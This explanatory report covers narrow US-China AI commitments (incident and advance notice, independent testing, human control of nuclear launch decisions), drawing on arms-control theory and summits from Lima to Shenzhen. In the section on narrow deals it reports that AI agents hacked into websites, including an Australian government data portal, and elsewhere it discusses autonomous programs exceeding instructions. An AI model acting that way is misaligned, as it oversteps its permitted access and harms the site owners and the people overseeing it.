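# Limited international commitments among major AI powers: advance notice, independent testing and human control of nuclear weapons

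## What a limited commitment between AI powers is

The United States and China are the two major AI powers, the states whose developers build the most capable AI systems. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Three days later President Donald Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two agreed that humans should take part in any military decision that involves AI, AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In September they had agreed to open a channel for AI incidents, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

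Promises like these are limited commitments, which are narrow obligations that states accept without settling their wider disputes. Three of them concern catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass casualties or comparable damage from causes such as an engineered pathogen, a large cyberattack or an AI system that its operators can no longer control.

A duty of advance notice requires a government to tell its rival before one of its developers trains, deploys or releases a highly capable system, one near or beyond the strongest models in use. Incident notice, which the September channel is for, is a separate duty that arises after a system has caused or nearly caused serious harm. Independent testing means that a body which neither built a model nor profits from its release examines it for dangerous abilities. Human control of nuclear weapons means that a person with enough time, information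 and authority decides whether to use them. Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that principle in 2024, but states do not agree on how much of each is enough.

The promises depend on different people. A president can order a general to keep a person in the launch decision, but notice and testing depend on companies. OpenAI or DeepSeek knows what it is about to train, and a government can pass on only what the company tells it. A promise of notice between two governments is therefore worth little unless each has some power over its own developers. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, describe AI laboratories as actors that can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design rules. The nuclear promise also concerns states with no leading AI developer, especially Russia.

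A limited commitment leaves at least four quarrels where they were:

- **Export controls.** The H200, a second-tier chip from the American firm Nvidia, is the most advanced AI chip that China can buy under licence, and Bessent says that Chinese buyers have ordered few of them while China builds its own. Trump said on 20 November that he would accept selling China no chips at all, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).
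- **Copying.** American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of training their models on the outputs of American ones. A few days before the Shenzhen meeting the United States and nine partners signed a declaration that promises joint action against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, as VOA reported in *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.)
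- **Taiwan.** Beijing claims the island, the United States arms it, and its factories make most of the world's most advanced chips.
- **Who writes the rules.** China wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. The Trump administration rejects that and works through direct talks and groups of partners. Asked about the declaration, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told reporters that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings, VOA reported.

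### Arms control and confidence-building

Arms control limits the weapons a state may have, such as the number of its missiles or the tonnage of its warships. A confidence-building measure makes a rival's conduct easier to understand without limiting its forces, and is usually not legally binding. The standard example is giving notice of a missile test, so that the other side's radar operators know what they are seeing when the missile is fired.

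Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, applies this distinction to the two measures Trump and Xi agreed on in September, an incident channel and a regular dialogue. Neither would restrain AI innovation in either country or change the balance of AI power between them, and neither includes verification or enforcement. She concludes that the measures are not AI arms control and are better judged by whether they reduce opacity and help the rivals communicate, so that an accident is less likely to escalate.

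This standard matters because people often fault such measures for failing to do things they were never meant to do. A hotline between China and the United States fails if nobody answers or if the person who answers knows nothing, not if it leaves both arsenals unchanged. Lonergan also finds some common ground for a hotline in a 2021 position paper, in which the Chinese government warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. But she adds that Beijing views the security risks of AI partly as risks to the regime and the Communist Party. The two governments may fear the same technology for somewhat different reasons, and so may differ over what counts as an incident.

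The three obligations are not all purely confidence-building measures. Advance notice is one, and so is independent testing as long as a bad result obliges nobody to act. If a failed test blocks a release, testing becomes a limit. Human control of nuclear weapons does more than make conduct easier to understand, because it prohibits a practice, though it does not reduce the number of warheads.

States also want different things from such deals. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) identifies three aims, which are disarmament, stability and advantage, and shows that the Nixon administration pursued several of them at once in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Limited commitments on AI aim mostly at stability, but a negotiator can draft one that constrains the other side more, and both governments know this.

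### Why openness is the hard part

A promise that nobody can check is weak. States could remedy this by letting each other inspect, but they seldom do, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why.

Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals rarely agree to limit their arms, when holding back equally would save both of them money without either losing relative strength. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating. They think this is incomplete, because a state can prove its good behaviour by opening its territory to inspectors. They argue that states refuse to do so because inspectors would learn more than whether the state is complying. An inspector who confirms that a military base holds no banned missiles has also learned the layout of the base.

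In their model, one state could arm and the other monitors it. Two conditions must hold together.

The *transparency requirement* concerns the state that could arm. It keeps its word only if the expected loss from being caught is at least as large as the temptation to cheat:

$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k + \delta\lambda\,[W_n - V_p]$$

Here $S$ is the surplus the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, and so the most the other side can offer as a reward for good behaviour. $\tau$ is the chance that monitoring detects cheating, $\lambda$ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and $k$ is the cost of that round. $W_n$ is what the cheater could expect from a conflict once newly armed, $V_p$ is what it gets if the other side catches and punishes it, and $\delta$ discounts the future. The left side is the reward the cheater stands to lose,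 either because monitors catch it or because the new weapon appears. The faster a state can arm, or the more it would gain by arming, the higher $\tau$ has to be, so the deal requires a minimum level of openness.

The *security requirement* limits how much a deal can let the monitoring state learn. If that state learns too much from inspections, it gains more by using the information to attack or to build exactly the right counter-weapon than by continuing with the deal. The inspected state foresees this and refuses inspections.

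Some level of inspection satisfies both sides if the floor lies below the ceiling, but not if it lies above, however sincerely both want a deal. The two states can still make a deal without inspections where spies and satellites already provide enough information to meet the floor.

In a simplified, hypothetical case, state B promises state A that it will not train a model above a certain size without giving notice first. The deal is worth 10 points a year more to each state than no deal. A secret breach would bring B 40 points if A missed it and nothing if A noticed, so B's expected gain from a breach is 40 points times the chance that A misses it. B keeps its word if that gain is no more than 10 points, which means A must have at least a 75% chance of catching a breach.

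Suppose B trains its models in a commercial data centre, and A's monitors are allowed to read the electricity meters and the logs of chip use. They would catch a breach 80% of the time, and any other information they gathered would be worth 3 points to A. A gets 10 points from the deal, so it has no reason to abandon it, and the deal survives.

If the army's targeting software runs in the same building, the deal fails even though neither government acts in bad faith. To catch 80% of breaches, the monitors would have to go inside and see what is running, which would expose secrets worth 15 points to A. A would rather have those 15 points than the 10 from honoring the deal, and B knows it, so B refuses. B offers instead to let the monitors work from outside the fence, where they would learn secrets worth only 4 points but catch only half of all breaches. B could then expect 20 points from cheating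 and 10 from honesty, so A refuses.

Finally, suppose B promises only to give A a week's warning before it releases a model to the public. Secretly breaking this promise would gain B at most 12 points, so a one-in-six chance of detection is enough to deter it, and the monitors outside the fence have a far better chance than that. The main argument for narrow commitments is that they need less verification because they are less tempting to break.

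The historical record fits the theory fairly well, at least in the cases Coe and Vaynman chose. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open dockyards where spies could count them. They reached no agreement on aircraft or land forces. Civilian aircraft factories could switch quickly to bombers, so only inspections could have verified a limit on them. Britain refused inspections because they would have exposed how run-down its stocks were. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard".

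Iraq in the 1990s is the grimmest case. The office Saddam Hussein assigned to hide his weapons programmes also handled his personal security, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams while the United States was trying to remove him from power. He obstructed inspections even when he had no weapons programmes left to hide. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and their mistake contributed to the 2003 war.

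In negotiations over the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, by contrast, the American side first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The negotiators settled on far narrower access. Under the American plan, this meant a single production plant, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles.

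AI looks more like the aircraft than the battleships. A large data centre is easy to see from orbit, but the same chips can serve a hospital, a chatbot or a weapons laboratory, and the building's exterior doesn't show which. Coe and Vaynman name cyber weapons as harder to limit than warships for this reason. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that inspections expose more when a technology has many military and civilian uses, because inspectors see more unrelated secrets while checking compliance.

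Coe and Vaynman argue, however, that inspection does less harm to a country with a free press when private firms run the facilities, because those facilities hold fewer state secrets. They also suggest having a third party carry out inspections and report only whether a state has complied. That idea is clearly appealing for testing AI models, but it works only if both sides trust the third party to report violations and keep spies out, and spies did infiltrate the inspections in Iraq.

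Openness also affects when states are willing to limit a weapon. They mostly wait until at least one of them has it, and Canfil (2019), in *Controlling Tomorrow*, attributes the delay to secrecy. The leader in a new technology keeps its work secret so that knowledge does not leak. Its rivals do the same, so the leader cannot tell how close behind they are. It assumes that its lead is safe and sees no reason to limit itself. By the time it learns otherwise, the technology is emerging or already in use. On this account, early limits appeal only to an unusually far-sighted leader with reason to think its lead will be short. Canfil supports the argument with two little-known cases, weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems, and with data on anticipatory agreements since 1850.

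American attitudes in November 2026 fit the first part of this account. Bessent thinks that China is "probably many years behind" in chips and wants American laboratories to keep their lead, so by Canfil's logic the US government should have little interest in limits. Yet Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks. Both can be right, because a government confident in its lead is unwilling to give up capability but less worried about sharing a little information, which is all that a limited commitment requires.

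### The argument over narrow deals

Supporters begin with dangers that both sides have reason to address even as rivals. The Straits Times lists attacks on infrastructure, AI help with biological weapons, and agents (AI programs that carry out online tasks on their own) that run out of control. The last has already happened. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in the newspaper, asks what would happen if something similar struck sensitive Chinese or American systems. He finds it unclear how either government would convince the other that the incident was not a deliberate attack.

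Limited commitments also require governments to give up little. A hotline doesn't require them to share chips or models, and Bessent defended the Shenzhen understanding on human control while insisting in the same interview that American laboratories must stay ahead.

A limited commitment can also give governments practice in dealing with each other. Communication about AI incidents has so far relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, VOA reported, citing Reuters. Those contacts end when the officials leave, but a standing channel would remain. Early rules on weapons have also sometimes served as a base for later law, as with the ban on explosive bullets in 1868 and the first rules on bombardment from the air in 1899.

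In a November 2026 paper, Perry World House, a global affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that an agreement would stay relevant for years even if AI advances quickly, because risk reduction depends on how fast armed forces can absorb AI, and they absorb it slowly. This is persuasive for nuclear command, where institutions change slowly, but much less so for advance notice of commercial models, which can go from a laboratory to millions of users without any military adoption.

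Critics reply that much of this lacks substance. Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ noted that nobody had given any detail of what they would contain, when negotiations would take place or how the guardrails would apply. In The Straits Times, the fund manager Stephen Wu asked whether the text on the incident channel defines an incident, and who is at each end of the line. The channel was not operational as of mid-November. The criticism is hard to dispute as a description of autumn 2026, but non-binding promises are not necessarily empty. If a promise names an office, a trigger and a deadline, the other side can hold a government to something definite, even without a court.

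A promise could also do harm by reassuring people too much. Officials who believe that a rival will warn them may watch it less carefully, and a false "all clear" is worse than no message. They can guard against this by treating an unverified promise as weak evidence and continuing satellite surveillance as before. Officials can also be too suspicious, as the case of Iraq shows. A state that refuses inspection may be hiding a weapon, or it may be protecting something else.

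Others worry that a narrow deal could displace stronger measures, because a president who has agreed to a hotline can point to it when people demand binding limits. This matters little between the two powers at present, since nobody is negotiating a treaty for a hotline to displace, and Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The objection is stronger in domestic politics, where legislatures can pass real rules but might treat a summit announcement as a reason to wait.

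The most hostile critics say that the honest side loses. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the premise that AI can greatly amplify a state's power. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, that creates a very large temptation to cheat, so an agreement would need a very high minimum level of openness. Critics of arms control in general add that governments grow attached to an agreement and overlook breaches to save it. This is a serious argument against a cap on how powerful a model may be, and no one has yet shown how to verify such a cap without revealing too much. The argument is weaker against a duty to give notice, because a state that keeps its word can still build whatever the cheater builds. The honest state does lose information, since it reveals its timetable and learns nothing in return. That loss may be small for the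 United States, where companies announce many of their models well ahead and the press reports on most of the rest. It could be larger for China, which is a reason to expect Beijing to be more reluctant about notice.

None of these arguments settles the matter for limited commitments in general, because so much depends on the wording and on what a state has to show. Four questions help to sort one promise from another, whether it concerns a missile launch or an unreleased model:

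1. *What does each state promise?* A duty to notify "serious incidents" differs from a duty to notify within a day when an AI system has broken into a foreign network. The second is a promise that a state can visibly break.
2. *What must it reveal?* This covers the notice or the test result itself, and also whatever the other side can work out from it, such as the size of a data centre or the weak points of a command system.
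3. *How would the other side notice a breach?* It may have its own satellites and spies, it may need inspectors, or it may find out only when the harm has happened.
4. *Why would each side accept or refuse?* The gains and the exposure are seldom equal, and politics at home shifts both. Jane Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement*, in the summary on New Books Network, traces some arms control deals to the uncertainty that follows a change of leader or social unrest, so a refusal under one government may not bind the next.

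## The promise to keep the nuclear launch decision in human hands

The United States and China have come closer to a joint written commitment on human control of nuclear weapons than on either of the other two obligations. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House account quoted by Lonergan. The promise did not require either government to reveal secrets or give up weapons, and it gave them no way to check on each other.

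### From the pledges of 2022 to Lima

In January 2022 the leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France jointly declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should ever start one. Each also promised to maintain and strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised or unintended use of nuclear weapons, according to the full text published by TASS as *Совместное заявление лидеров стран ядерной "пятерки" о недопущении войны. Полный текст*. They did not mention AI, but a machine firing missiles on a false alarm would clearly be unintended use. The promise still matters because Russia made it and has not joined the later statements on human control.

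Later that year the United States, Britain and France made a more exact pledge, promising "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. This covers more than the decision itself. Informing it includes the work of the officers who judge whether a radar has picked up missiles or something harmless, and executing it includes passing the order to the crews. A president could give the launch order personally and still break the pledge if nobody had checked the machine-generated warning he was acting on.

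The US State Department then tried to get other governments to adopt the pledge. In February 2023 it included a nuclear passage in a draft declaration on the responsible military use of AI. By November, 45 other countries had endorsed the declaration, but the nuclear passage was no longer in it, as Breaking Defense reported in *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023). Bonnie Jenkins, the department's ambassador-at-large for arms control, said that many governments had welcomed the passage, but that consultations had shown the link between AI and nuclear weapons was "an area that requires much more discussion". The department removed the passage so that it would not discourage states from endorsing the rest.

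Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, that same week. A few days earlier, the South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, had reported that they were about to pledge to ban AI in autonomous weapons such as drones and in the control of nuclear warheads. Joe Wang, a former official at the State Department and the National Security Council, told Breaking Defense that a nuclear pledge was the easiest one to secure, since "even the craziest dictator can probably agree". After the meeting, Biden said that experts from the two countries would discuss the risks and safety of AI, but he did not mention nuclear weapons in that connection.

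Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, had warned beforehand that the two sides might not be ready for a formal agreement. He said China often refuses to endorse "responsible" military practices because it considers the word politically loaded and without objective meaning, and that it was trying to counterbalance American efforts to write the standards. On his account, China objected at least partly to who was writing the standards, which would help explain why it agreed to a statement between the two presidents in Lima after staying out of an American declaration with 45 other signatories.

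The Lima phrase does not define control. A president who questions his generals for twenty minutes takes the decision himself, but so does one who has ninety seconds to accept a machine's recommendation. It is also unclear when a decision happens. A leader who switched on an automatic system in a crisis could claim to have decided at that moment, hours before any missile was launched.

China's narrow definition of autonomous weapons gives some reason for concern about how it would interpret "human control". Breaking Defense noted that Beijing tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight at all and nobody can shut it off. China can therefore support a ban on autonomous weapons that would leave almost all of them legal. If Beijing applied similar reasoning to nuclear launch systems, it would count nearly any system with an off switch as under human control.

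The promise has no legal force either, because neither leader signed a text and a readout is only a government's own summary of a conversation. The promise gives neither side the right to ask how the other is keeping it, or to send inspectors.

The Lima commitment is also narrower than the 2022 pledge, because it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the actions that inform that decision or carry it out. The United States has made both promises, so its stated commitments go further than China's.

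### The 2025 UN resolution and the states that refused it

In October 2025 Mexico and five other states without nuclear weapons tried to turn these separate statements into a general rule by proposing a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 covers the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which a state learns of an attack, orders a launch and controls its weapons. The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

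The text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), is not legally binding. In it the Assembly did four things:

- It demanded human control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that contain AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons altogether.
- It urged nuclear powers to publish policies and doctrines which affirm that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to explain how they put this into practice.
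- It called for common understandings and confidence-building measures.
- It placed the subject on its agenda for the session that began in autumn 2026.

The Assembly also took note of the French and British pledge and of the Lima meeting between China and the United States, attributing the same phrase to them jointly. It urged other states to make similar declarations. It did not cite pledges by Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

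Britain, France and the United States gave their reasons jointly in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), dated 31 October, after the resolution had passed in committee. They objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, but repeated their commitment to human control of all actions critical to informing and executing a nuclear decision. The Trump administration thus renewed the 2022 pledge, which is wider than the one made at Lima, in the same statement that explained why it could not support the resolution.

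Their stated reason is weak, because the Assembly did acknowledge benefits, although those it listed concern nuclear disarmament, such as better verification. The three governments presumably meant benefits for running nuclear forces, and RSIS reads their statement that way. Mexico rejected that argument during the debate. It warned against "a narrative of the benefits of artificial intelligence for military purposes" and said that talk of efficiency only reinforces a more efficient militarisation, as quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 5*.

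The United States gave a further reason when it opposed a broader resolution on military AI in 2025, after supporting a similar text in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that it told the committee the resolution risked leading to a "global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The broader resolution received 167 votes for and 5 against. Many states, probably including France and Britain, were therefore willing to discuss military AI at the UN and withheld their support only when the subject was nuclear command.

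Russia objected that it was premature for the General Assembly to take up the question before the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves, according to RSIS. RSIS also writes that China's reasons resembled those of the other nuclear powers, though China abstained rather than voting against the resolution. Pakistan complained that the resolution overlooked dangers outside NC3 and how much nuclear states differ in managing these systems and in what they disclose about them.

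A government can thus accept the principle and reject the text without contradicting itself. For China, the text's broader scope is a plausible reason. China promised in Lima to keep the launch decision in human hands, while the Assembly demanded control and oversight of whole systems. Scope explains less about Britain, France and the United States, whose own pledge is nearly as broad as the text.

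Some states would find it harder than others to publish a doctrine on who controls their nuclear weapons. Israel cannot publish one without abandoning its policy of neither confirming nor denying that it has such weapons. A state with a small arsenal may also want to keep its rivals unsure how it transmits launch orders, because an enemy who knew could plan to block them.

It probably also matters that states without nuclear weapons wrote this resolution for states that have them. RSIS suggests that the nuclear powers voted as they did to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding text can create. The Assembly would have gained a standard for judging them, which later resolutions could have tightened. By contrast, when a president affirms human control in a readout, his own government interprets the statement.

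The vote is therefore better evidence that these states do not want others to define human control for them than that any of them wants a machine to launch its missiles. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an Indian assessment, likewise attributes the resolution's limits to rivalry, uneven commitments and the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

The same division persisted in 2026. At the first UN gathering on military AI, held in Geneva in June under a separate resolution, governments and civil society groups spent most of the time on conventional operations, though many participants insisted that humans must decide on any nuclear use (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nine nuclear-armed states, which had boycotted the conference, to ensure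 human control of their weapons (Associated Press, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of weapons*, The Times of Israel).

### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

The subject came up again in a different form when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The evidence for what they agreed is an interview Bessent gave to CNBC the next day. He said the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, he also said in the interview that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

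According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks contained this understanding. Trump told NBC only that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. Bessent spoke of military operations, but the Chinese government's account of the September summit, quoted by Lonergan, affirmed more generally that "AI must be kept under human control". That sentence does not mention weapons or armed forces, so the American and Chinese versions are compatible but do not make the same promise.

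His three versions also differ in scope. The first covers every military decision that an AI system makes, down to a drone's choice of target in a skirmish. The other two cover only major actions, and he did not say what makes an action major. If the first version is right, both armed forces have accepted a far-reaching restriction on autonomous weapons. Under the other two, they could keep building almost everything they build now.

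The Shenzhen understanding is wider than the one in Lima because it covers conventional war as well as the decision to launch nuclear weapons. It is also weaker, because Bessent spoke of humans being *involved*, whereas Biden and Xi affirmed human *control*. An officer who approves a list of targets without time to read it is involved in the strike but hardly controls it.

A nuclear strike is a major military action on any ordinary reading, so the understanding should include it, though Bessent did not say so. He mentioned nuclear weapons separately, when he described a "very robust discussion" about containing their growth, according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Nothing in his account suggests that the new understanding replaces Lima, and a Chinese or American official who wanted the firmer promise would still do better to quote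 Lima.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI so they can decide faster than their opponents. Unless governments specify which decisions must stay with people, he said, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He also thinks researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war, and should work them out before a catastrophe occurs.

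Trump and Xi also met Putin that day, and the three did publish a text. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a formula Ronald Reagan used in 1984 and the United States and the Soviet Union adopted jointly in 1985. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The other three points concern UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts. The three governments published nearly identical versions that differ mainly in the order of the names, according to *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026).

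Newsbomb's *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026), which printed the full text in Greek, pointed out that the declaration does not mention AI. The declaration also omits the January 2022 commitment to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised or unintended use, the danger that AI raises. The three leaders therefore put less in writing about that danger in 2026 than they or their predecessors had four years earlier, when Britain and France also signed.

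The leaders set no timetable for the dialogue. Putin acknowledged that the declaration contained no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association in Washington, called the sentence on nuclear war "positive" but asked for action on disarmament.

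Still, the dialogue could finally put human control on the agenda. Russia said in 2025 that the nuclear powers should discuss the question among themselves before the General Assembly did, and three of them have now promised to talk about nuclear risks. China refuses three-way negotiations on reducing arsenals because its own is much smaller. That objection does not apply to human control, which does not require states to count or give up warheads.

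| Text | States | What people must control | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge of 2022 | United States, Britain, France | All actions critical to informing and executing a nuclear decision | Public pledge, repeated in October 2025 |
| Lima, November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Summit readout |
| UN resolution, December 2025 | 118 in favour, none of them nuclear-armed | NC3 systems, with or without AI | Non-binding resolution |
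| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | United States, China | Human involvement in "any military decisions" by AI, or only in "major" actions | Bessent's television interview |
| Three-leader declaration, November 2026 | United States, China, Russia | Nothing on human control or AI | Joint written statement |

### What an unchecked promise is worth

Governments give up very little by making this promise. No nuclear power has announced that it wants a computer to start a nuclear war, and Britain, France and the United States call human control their long-standing policy. A military that has never had an automatic launch system loses nothing when its government renounces one. This is also why two governments that agree on little else could agree on the promise.

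Declaring an existing policy can still be useful, because undeclared policies are easier to change. The American pledge of 2022 survived the change from Biden to Trump, who has discarded many of his predecessor's positions. This is only weak evidence that the pledge made a difference, since the Trump administration might have kept people in charge of nuclear weapons anyway. But an officer who opposes a future plan to automate part of the launch process can now cite two presidents. Other governments can also cite them, and the General Assembly did so within thirteen months of Lima.

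Critics say the promise forbids something nobody was planning, but the events of 2023 suggest that it is not trivial. The State Department needed to remove the principle from a declaration that year to collect endorsements. Wang's remark about the craziest dictator still supports the critics as much as it supports him, since a rule that even such a dictator would accept may not change anyone's behaviour.

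Plans may also change. Kimball's speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026) quotes the commander of American nuclear forces as saying in March that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to his command's mission, where they help analyse large streams of data. He was not describing machines that decide to launch, but a state is more likely to lose human control through a series of such steps, each reasonable on its own, than through a single order to hand over that decision. A promise is easiest to make before any state has a programme to defend, though Canfil's history of arms control suggests that states usually wait too long. The Lima promise covers only the launch decision, which is the last step in the series.

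The second criticism is that nobody can check the promise. This is true and unlikely to change. To confirm that a person decides whether the United States launches missiles after a warning, Chinese inspectors would have to study the software and procedures of the American command system, and they would learn how to cut the president off from his forces. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, such an inspection would reveal far more than the inspected state could safely allow. It would also prove little, because engineers could replace the software the day after the inspectors left.

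An unverifiable promise can hold if states gain little by breaking it secretly. A state might automate its retaliation to convince an enemy that no first strike could prevent a reply, but this deters the enemy only if the enemy knows about the system. The state with the strongest reason to break the promise therefore also has a reason to announce the breach.

This argument has limits, because a government might automate in secret to make sure it could strike back, or to launch faster in a war it already expected. It might also breach the promise without noticing, as its officers gradually stopped questioning the machine. Foreign inspectors would probably miss that kind of breach, because the software and the formal procedure could look the same as before.

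The third criticism is that the promise can weaken deterrence. A state may fear that a sudden attack would kill its leaders and cut its communications before anyone could order retaliation. That prospect may tempt its enemy to attack. A machine that retaliated without orders would remove the temptation, and a state that renounces such a machine loses that protection.

One can set out the trade in a simple inequality. Let $a_h$ be the yearly chance that the enemy attacks when humans must order the reply, and $a_m$ the lower chance when a machine will reply for certain. Let $f_h$ and $f_m$ be the yearly chances of a launch by mistake under each arrangement. If a war that begins by mistake is as bad as one that begins with an attack, automation makes nuclear war less likely only when

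$$a_h - a_m > f_m - f_h$$

An automated launch system must deter more attacks than the number of mistaken launches it adds. Suppose, with invented figures, that it halves the yearly chance of an attack from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. It must then add less than 1 mistaken launch per 1,000 years of operation. To be 95% confident of that from experience alone, engineers would need about 3,000 years of operation without a mistaken launch.

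They could turn to simulations, but these help only if they resemble a real attack. RSIS notes that developers have little data for training or testing AI for nuclear command, and that a system that does well in simulations may fail in real use. A state could therefore adopt such a machine without a good estimate of the right side of the inequality. If the enemy was already unlikely to attack, the left side is small too.

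States have other ways to guarantee retaliation. They can hide missiles on submarines, or authorize officers to act if they lose contact with the capital. Britain's prime minister writes letters to submarine commanders with instructions for that event. A person still makes the decision, so the Lima promise allows these methods. The objection is strongest for a state with few weapons, no reliable submarines and an enemy that could find its leaders, which describes North Korea better than it describes China or the United States.

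The first and third criticisms also conflict. The promise can weaken deterrence only if some government had a use for automating the launch decision, and in that case it restrains a real choice.

Supporters of disarmament worry instead that human control could make nuclear weapons look acceptable. Zimbabwe (2025) voted for the UN resolution but told the committee that it did so "not as a license for any use or threat of use". The Lima promise can help prevent only wars that a machine might start or hasten by mistake. People have come close to nuclear war without AI, and a president who deliberately orders a launch does not break the promise.

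Governments could make the promise more useful without admitting inspectors, for example by publishing some of their rules, as the Assembly's request for published doctrines suggests. A state could announce that at least two officers must confirm a warning from independent sensors before it reaches the president, or that no system may shorten the time he has to decide. Neither statement would reveal codes or communications lines. A rival could not verify these rules but could ask about them in talks, and the state's own officers would know if someone broke them.

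## Extending human control to nuclear warning and command systems

The Lima promise covers a leader's decision to use nuclear weapons, but nearly everything the leader knows about an attack by then comes from sensors, software and officers. In September 2026, shortly before that month's summit, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed rules that go beyond the final decision. Their proposals appeared side by side in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Reuters described them in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

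Both have taken part in an unofficial, or "Track II", dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since October 2019. The dialogue had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The participants cannot commit their governments, but their work feeds into official discussions. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when Reuters reported on them.

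### What Sisson and Jiang propose

Sisson proposes that only a human be allowed to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous program can malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall into a third party's hands. The country it hits may be unable to tell whether its rival ordered the attack, and may have only minutes to decide how to respond. Attacks on NC3 are especially alarming because a government planning a first strike would want to disable those systems first, so officers who suddenly lose their satellites have to consider whether missiles will follow.

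Jiang wants explicit red lines that prohibit AI from deciding independently to use nuclear weapons and from attacking nuclear command systems by itself. He would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. Sisson proposes nearly the same limit on attacks against nuclear command, and neither proposal would prohibit an attack that a person orders.

Jiang (2026) had gone further in May, suggesting in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that the two countries explore a commitment not to attack each other's AI systems within NC3. This would rule out corrupting the data that a system learns from or analyses (data poisoning). The former Pentagon official Colin Kahl responded to an earlier framework, which Sisson set out in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, by suggesting a mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with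 the other side's NC3.

These versions would constrain the United States very differently. Jiang writes that Washington has for years pursued a "left-of-launch" strategy, which aims to disable enemy missiles before launch, partly by using cyber operations to disrupt command systems. Sisson's rule would allow all of this as long as a person gave the order. Kahl's pledge would allow it only without AI, and Jiang's May version would put some targets off limits. Sisson's rule is therefore the easiest for Washington to accept, but it would reassure Beijing the least.

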